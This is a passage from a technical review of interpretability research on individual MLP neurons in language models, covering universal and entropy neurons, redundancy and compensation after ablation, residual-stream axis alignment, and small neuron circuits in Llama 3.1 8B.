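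Voita and colleagues also found many dead neurons, which never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens. These made up over 70% of some layers in the largest model, all in the first half of the network. The same model had 5,351 neurons that each detected between one and five tokens, usually variants of one word. More than 80% of these detectors wrote a vector pointing away from the tokens they detected, which would help remove information about the current word before the model predicts the next one.

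Like GPT-2, OPT was trained with dropout, so these findings show only that neurons with narrow functions can develop despite dropout. Pythia has no exact equivalent of the dead neurons because its GELU function rarely outputs exactly zero.

### When universal neurons emerge

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five of Stanford's GPT2-small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. They applied the threshold to each pair of models separately instead of averaging over pairs, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% above.

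| Training step | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Changing the threshold affects the number of universal neurons much more than training for longer does. Most of the growth in that number happened before step 100,000, which was a quarter of the way through training and the earliest checkpoint examined. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

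Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing "all non-universal neurons" reportedly changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT2-small works almost normally without about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. Nandan and colleagues may have removed fewer non-universal neurons than this description suggests.

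Even a fair comparison might reveal little about the text features these neurons track. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text marker. If some of them help produce massive activations, removing them could greatly harm the model's performance for that reason alone.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons have the same function in models from different developers. Entropy neurons, for example, change a model's confidence without changing its top prediction. Gurnee and colleagues noticed the first one, neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium, because it seemed to have no effect. It has the fifteenth-largest weights in the model, but its direct effect on the token scores varies less from token to token than any other neuron's.

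Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons have an effect. The unembedding almost ignores a few directions in the residual stream. Let $u$ be the part of the final vector that it reads and $n$ the part that it ignores. With RMSNorm, leaving out the learned scale, the token scores are approximately

$$\frac{W_U u}{\sqrt{(\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2)/d}}$$

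where $W_U$ is the unembedding and $d$ is the number of residual coordinates. An entropy neuron makes $n$ longer, which shrinks every score by the same factor. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Doubling the denominator reduces the scores to 2 and 1 and the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average values in GPT2-small, either letting the normalisation respond or holding it constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but made the effect on the loss much smaller for six entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the same mechanism. Ablating three entropy neurons in GPT2-medium reduced the entropy of its predictions by over 3% but changed the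 loss by only 0.1%. Ablating them in a version of the model without LayerNorm had no measurable effect.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, as well as in GPT-2, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The Pythia results show that these neurons can develop without dropout. However, Stolfo and colleagues did not match activations between model families, so their results show only that the function recurs. They also compared entropy neurons with other neurons rather than with random mixtures of neurons.

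The weights give some evidence that single neurons perform this function. In GPT2-small, the ignored directions span 12 of 768 dimensions, so a random vector would have only about an eighth of its length there. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. A random mixture of the layer's neurons would write mostly elsewhere, because it would include the outputs of thousands of ordinary neurons.

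*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that entropy neurons have smaller weights than other neurons in Llama-3-8B but larger weights in GPT-2. A search that starts with neurons that have large weights could therefore miss them in Llama. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses such a search and finds that entropy neurons largely stay the same when a base model is trained further.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons in Pythia-410M. These neurons move the model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. When neuron 417 in layer 23 is more active, the predictions become less confident and closer to those frequencies. It does this by suppressing common tokens, which Pythia on average predicts more often than their frequency justifies. This fits the built-in bias towards common words that Macocco and colleagues found in the outlier dimensions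 of a larger Pythia model.

### Duplicate neurons and dropout

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, including several that respond to the same word. This seems wasteful, because one neuron with larger output weights could do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues consider five explanations:

- Weight decay may favour spreading a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout may favour spare copies.
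- Some copies may be left over from earlier in training.
- The copies may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones.
- Each copy may make its own errors, so that averaging them gives a more accurate result.

Weight decay is a weaker explanation than it first appears, at least for ReLU neurons, because it neither encourages nor discourages exact copies. Let $a$ be the length of a neuron's input weights and $b$ the length of its output weights. The neuron's effect is proportional to $ab$. For a given effect, the penalty $a^2+b^2$ is smallest when $a=b$, where it equals $2ab$. Two identical neurons with half the effect each have a minimum penalty of $ab$, so the total is still $2ab$.

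Gurnee and colleagues largely discount dropout because it acts only on the MLP output. Two exact copies of a neuron in the same layer both add to that output before dropout acts, so dropping a coordinate removes both contributions to it. Copies in different layers could still provide some protection, because each layer's output has its own dropout.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal duplicates, which they take as support for the last two explanations. The weights were more similar in GPT2-small than in GPT2-medium or Pythia-160M. Both GPT-2 models used the same dropout rate, so dropout alone can't explain the difference between them.

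### Compensation after ablation

A model can also have spare capacity in whole layers. An earlier study of GPT-2 found "backup" attention heads that become more important when researchers remove the main ones, and suggested that dropout was responsible. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) tested this in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, trained without any form of dropout.

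They asked the model to complete 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output from another prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the token the model had originally predicted. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before.

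Later MLP layers also compensated. They normally reduce the score of the most likely token, but they reduced it less when an attention layer that had been raising it was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that had added 2 to the score would lower the final score by only about 0.6.

Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout. McGrath and colleagues did not train a matching model with dropout, so dropout might still increase compensation. They also ablated whole layers, so the results don't show whether the redundancy lies in single neurons. Still, if removing a neuron has little effect on the output, the model may have used that neuron and compensated for its absence.

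One result suggests that dropout may influence how layers interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi don't show this pattern.

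Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be the dropout that GPT-2 and Phi-3 apply after their attention and MLP layers. This is plausible because dropout would make precise cancellation less reliable, but these families also differ in many other ways. Even if the explanation is correct, it would not be evidence for or against alignment with axes, because rotating the residual stream leaves cosine similarities unchanged.

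### More seeds and the residual stream

Researchers can now repeat the search for universal neurons on many more models trained without dropout. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten seeds per size. The new runs vary both the initial weights and the training batches, and van der Wal and colleagues used them to study accuracy, linguistic information and the stability of training. Calculating excess correlation at every size would test whether larger models have fewer universal neurons.

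*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released "weight-seed" models share the same initial weights and data order. Matching neurons in those models would therefore be poor evidence of recurrence across seeds.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used the new seeds to study the residual stream. They recorded the activity of each residual coordinate on 627 sentences, matched it to the most similar coordinate in another model, and tested the match on sentences they had held back. They then repeated the process after randomly rotating one of the models.

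With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation across 12 pairs of models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, and it was higher with the original axes in every pair. In a separate comparison between seeds at five Pythia sizes, the original axes' advantage rose from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, so training produced most of it. In most of the 12 models, residual coordinates also matched linguistic features slightly better than rotated axes did.

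This is the best evidence that alignment in Pythia's residual stream may extend beyond a few outliers, but the effect is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues could easily have missed it when they found Pythia's residual coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. de Varda and colleagues found rotations that matched the other models far better than the original axes did.

Outlier dimensions might explain part of the advantage. If one coordinate varies much more than the rest, a random rotation mixes it into every axis, which makes each axis a worse match for ordinary coordinates. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token and any final punctuation, which would exclude many massive activations, but some outlier dimensions are large at most tokens. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before rotating would show how much outlier dimensions matter.

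*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. McCann compared nine seeds of Pythia-70M and calculated the rotation that best maps one model's residual stream onto another's. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed failed on the others, but after this rotation it worked nearly as well on them as on its own model. The rotation also looked random, since its distance from the identity matrix was within 0.1% of the $\sqrt{2d}$ expected for a random rotation.

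That distance can't distinguish a random rotation from a simple reordering of the coordinates. For an orthogonal matrix $P$,

$$\lVert P-I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(P)$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(P)$ of a reordering is the number of coordinates that stay in place, which averages 1 if the reordering is random. With Pythia-70M's 512 coordinates, the expected distance is therefore about 32 in both cases. McCann also found that the rotation's eigenvalues were distributed like those of a random rotation, but the eigenvalues of a large random reordering are spread almost as evenly.

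These tests show that coordinates with the same index in different seeds don't correspond. They are much weaker evidence that no coordinate has a counterpart at a different index. A more direct test would examine the entries of the fitted matrix. If coordinates have counterparts, some rows should have one entry close to 1 or −1, whereas nearly all the entries of a random rotation would be small.

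## Circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1

Universal neurons show that single neurons can take on the same role in several training runs, but they don't show that a model can do a whole task with a few neurons. Researchers test this by looking for a circuit, a small part of a model that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons are enough to make a verb agree with its subject. For this task in the same model, circuits built from neurons are about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP layers' output.

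### How researchers measure a circuit

A circuit consists of nodes, such as MLP neurons, and sometimes the connections between them. To test a circuit, researchers leave its nodes unchanged and set every other node to its average value over a dataset. This procedure, called mean ablation, removes the information that the ablated nodes carry about a particular text but keeps any constant values that the model relies on, such as Llama 2's massive activations.

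The researchers also need a number $m$ that measures the behaviour. For verb agreement, $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Let $m(M)$ be its average in the full model, $m(C)$ its average when only the circuit's nodes work normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ its average when every node is ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

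where $M\setminus C$ is the model with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task.

Suppose the full model scores the correct verb 5 points above the incorrect one, and 1 point above it with every node ablated. If the difference is 4.6 points with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the difference is 1.4 points with the circuit removed, its completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

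The standard agreement task has four kinds of sentence.

| Structure | Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each sentence has a counterpart with the subject switched from singular to plural or vice versa, which changes the correct verb form. Comparing the two sentences shows which nodes respond to the subject's number.

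### An early result in favour of SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this task to compare SAE features with what they called neurons in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The 2025 version added Gemma-2-2B, where the corresponding numbers were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons.

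They also trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learned to rely on gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Ablating the 55 SAE features most responsible for this reduced the figure to 54.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Ablating 55 neurons chosen in the same way reduced it only to 73.2%.

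Marks and colleagues compared SAE features with coordinates of the vectors their SAEs read (the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers), not with MLP neurons. They state in a footnote that they use "neuron" for any single axis of a model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. These results are therefore weaker evidence against MLP neurons as units than they seem.

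Counting nodes also favours the SAE somewhat. An SAE doesn't reproduce its input exactly, and the circuit can include the remaining error as a node. Each error node is a whole vector, with 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M, but it counts the same as a single coordinate. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the features alone didn't capture everything the model needed. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes make the comparison unfair.

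### MLP neurons compared with the MLP's output

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They built separate circuits from MLP neurons and from the coordinates of MLP layer outputs, attention layer outputs, and the residual stream. For the last three, they also built circuits from SAE features.

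For each set of nodes, they found a circuit in four steps:

1. Take 300 pairs of twin sentences and record every node's value in both.
2. Estimate each node's effect. One method, integrated gradients, moves the node's value from one twin's to the other's in ten small steps, averages the gradient of $m$ along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in value.
3. Average these estimates over the pairs and keep the $k$ nodes with the largest effects.
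4. Mean-ablate the rest and measure faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, even though each MLP layer in the model has 14,336 neurons to choose from and only 4,096 output coordinates.

The down-projection explains how the same computation can look so different. Suppose the activation of neuron $i$ changes by $\Delta$ when the subject becomes plural. The MLP's output changes by $\Delta w_i$, where $w_i$ is the neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$. If $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the output, the effect on $m$ is approximately

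$$\Delta\,(g\cdot w_i) = \Delta\sum_{k=1}^{4096} g_k\,w_{ik}$$

A circuit of neurons needs only one node to keep this effect, while a circuit of output coordinates needs many, because each coordinate carries only one term of the sum. If all the terms were equal, keeping half of the effect would take 2,048 coordinates. Real terms differ in size and sign, but the effect is still spread over many coordinates unless $w_i$ lies near an axis.

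Arora and colleagues found that the estimated effects of MLP neurons varied more than those of the other nodes and included more extreme values, so it took fewer neurons to reach the same total effect. The most important neurons were spread fairly evenly through the model's layers, while the most important MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers. The researchers attribute the neurons' advantage to the elementwise nonlinearity, which privileges the neuron axes but not the output axes.

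Dropout is an unlikely explanation. Meta doesn't report using it for the Llama models, and dropout is usually applied to the MLP's output coordinates, not its neurons. If dropout aligned features with the coordinates it switches off, using it there should have made the output circuits smaller. The comparison is therefore evidence against dropout as the cause even if Meta did use it in the usual place.

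This comparison differs from a random-rotation control in two ways. The down-projection maps 14,336 neuron activations to 4,096 output coordinates, so the two sets of axes describe different spaces. Training can also give some output coordinates outliers, so they aren't random directions. Randomly rotating each layer's neuron activations and searching for a circuit again would test the neuron axes more directly. If the neurons' advantage comes from their axes, the circuits found after rotation should be much larger.

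### Reaching 200 neurons

Llama's neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than its SAE circuits when Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect with integrated gradients. They closed the gap by switching to their method, RelP, which computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model. RelP freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the SiLU function at their values for the current text, so the remaining calculation consists of sums and products.

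RelP halves the gradients at the products in Llama's gated MLP to avoid counting credit twice. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, multiplying each input by its gradient credits both inputs with 6, a total of 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. Without this correction, the credit would double at every MLP layer along a path. RelP needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. The researchers use the simplified copy only to choose neurons, and they test the finished circuit in the original model.

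About 200 neurons chosen with RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to SAE features. That is 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position.

Neuron circuits also worked well in two Gemma 2 models. In Gemma-2-2B, they were again about 100 times smaller than MLP output circuits and close in size to SAE circuits, even when the SAEs had about 65,000 features. This helps explain why Marks and colleagues needed 50,000 "neurons" in the same model.

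The 200 neurons still depend on the attention layers, which have to carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. The test leaves these layers running and ablates only the other MLP neurons. The connections between neurons are less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

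The task is also very regular, since every sentence of a given type has its subject in the same position. The researchers partly addressed this by choosing neurons without the twin sentences, measuring each neuron's effect relative to zero. Neuron circuits were still much smaller than MLP output circuits. But the sentences came from the same templates, so the result doesn't show that 200 neurons would be enough for agreement in ordinary text.

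Another benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tested how well several methods locate a variable that a model uses in a task. SAE features did no better than "neurons", but the term here refers to the untransformed coordinates of a hidden vector, not to MLP neurons. The best method, distributed alignment search, uses examples of the variable to learn which directions represent it. Its success suggests that the variables often don't lie along single coordinates, though it also had the advantage of supervision. In a follow-up competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that transform the vector nonlinearly did substantially better still.

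*MIB* also has a test for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Arora and colleagues used it to check RelP on Llama 3.1. RelP's average error was 0.08, matching the best existing method and far below the 0.74 for random selection. RelP is therefore a sound way to find important parts of a model, but this result is not evidence about whether neurons are the right parts to use.

### From Dallas to Austin

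Arora and colleagues then traced a two-step reasoning task in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model can first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had studied the same kind of question in 2025 using cross-layer transcoders, which learn a new set of features, as SAEs do.

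For the Dallas question, the researchers kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely answers. They left out 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, which left 257. They read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, chose 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups.

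| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Not stated |
| Say a capital | 4 | Descriptions all mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model. To test whether the groups affect the answer, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the State group did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had suitable descriptions and high scores.

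The failure of the State group shows why the steering test is necessary. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by reading their descriptions and already knew which groups they hoped to find, which weakens the match with the earlier study as evidence. The other 234 of the 257 neurons remain unexplained. Steering is better evidence, but the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group. Applying the same range of multipliers to random groups of the unexplained neurons would show how often a group changes the answer by chance.

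Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. This alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, for example from Austin to Texas. The model seems to represent the state before it answers, and this one neuron plays a large part in turning that state into its capital.

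### Descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1

The neuron descriptions come from Transluce, an AI research lab. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for about 5 cents each.

Choi and colleagues start with the passages on which a neuron is most active, taken from chatbot conversations and web text. One language model reads 10 to 20 of these passages and writes a description, and the process repeats until there are 25 candidates. They score each candidate by how well a second model can use it to predict the neuron's activity on other passages, much as Cunningham and colleagues did, and keep the best one.

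Llama's gated MLP multiplies two numbers to get each neuron's activation, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues therefore describe each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones. For example, one neuron has strongly positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest.

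On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those written by a human expert, one of the researchers, scored 0.55. The model that predicted the activity had been fine-tuned on automatic descriptions, which could have given them an advantage. With a model that had no such training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34, but the fall in both scores shows how much the scores depend on the model that makes the predictions.

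These scores don't measure basis alignment, because Choi and colleagues did not describe random directions in the same layers for comparison. The descriptions also focus on a neuron's strongest activations, but a neuron may affect an answer at a much lower activation, where the description no longer fits. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggest that superposition may be the cause.

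The agreement circuits contain similar mismatches. The automatic description of neuron 4140 in layer 17 is "words indicating qualities or categories". When Arora and colleagues read the passages themselves, they found that the neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. A model needs to know whether a noun is plural to choose between "has" and "have", but somebody relying on the description would probably have missed the connection.

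Arora and colleagues used addition as a test that doesn't depend on descriptions. They gave the model 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose RelP scores distinguished answers ending in a particular digit from all others. They measured this with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect separation. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron had an AUC of 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less.

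A search through so many neurons might find good matches by chance, so the researchers also looked for neurons that track the answer's remainder after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have little to do with base-10 notation, the AUC stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the digit neurons are unlikely to be chance matches.

These neurons don't necessarily have a single meaning, though. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 separates sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, yet its description concerns the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, which tracks sums ending in 7, has a description about years such as 2017 and 1797 in discussions of US presidents. Those years at least end in 7, but the first neuron seems to do one thing in arithmetic and something else in ordinary text. A small circuit needs neurons that are informative within the task, and polysemantic neurons can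 be informative if their other meanings don't come up there.

### Whether the same neurons recur across examples

A circuit found by averaging over many sentences might not describe how the model handles each one. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

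For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes selected in at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's selected nodes that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the circuit and compared the drop in accuracy on its task with the average drop when they ablated the other tasks' circuits instead.

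| Nodes | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole layers and heads are consistent but not specific. They contain mostly the same MLP layers for every task, so ablating one task's circuit damages unrelated tasks about as much as that task. Ablating a neuron circuit mainly damages its own task, but few of the circuit's neurons recur from one example to the next. Ablation didn't reduce accuracy on one task, which was identifying who receives an object in a sentence.

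A consistency of about 4% does not rule out a stable circuit of 200 neurons, because the two studies select very different numbers of neurons. Even in the model with the fewest neurons, 10% is about 22,900. If the same 200 neurons were essential to every example, they would make up less than 1% of that selection, and thousands of neurons with tiny effects could still differ between examples. Li and Subramani also selected only 1% of neurons, and consistency was still far lower than for whole layers and heads. But 1% is about 2,300 neurons in that model, more than ten times as many as in the agreement circuit.

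The sentences in the agreement task are also much more alike than a set of science questions. Different questions require different facts, so it would be surprising if the model used the same neurons for all of them. Low consistency may partly reflect this variety, but it still means that a list of neurons averaged over examples can poorly describe how the model answers any particular question.

The neurons in a circuit also depend on the method used to find them. For the same task, the circuits found with integrated gradients and with RelP had an average overlap of only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical circuits and 0 no neurons in common. A faithful circuit is therefore not necessarily the only one. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post on models trained to have few nonzero weights, raises the concern that methods that search for a small working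 part of a network may construct a circuit the model doesn't normally use. Such methods can succeed on some image tasks even when the network's weights are random. This is less of a problem for Arora and colleagues because they rank neurons by estimated effect instead of training a mask to make the circuit work, and they test the circuit on new sentences.

When Li and Subramani repeated their tests with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits. They were about equally specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. If circuits vary between examples nearly as much with features as with neurons, the neuron axes alone are unlikely to be the cause.
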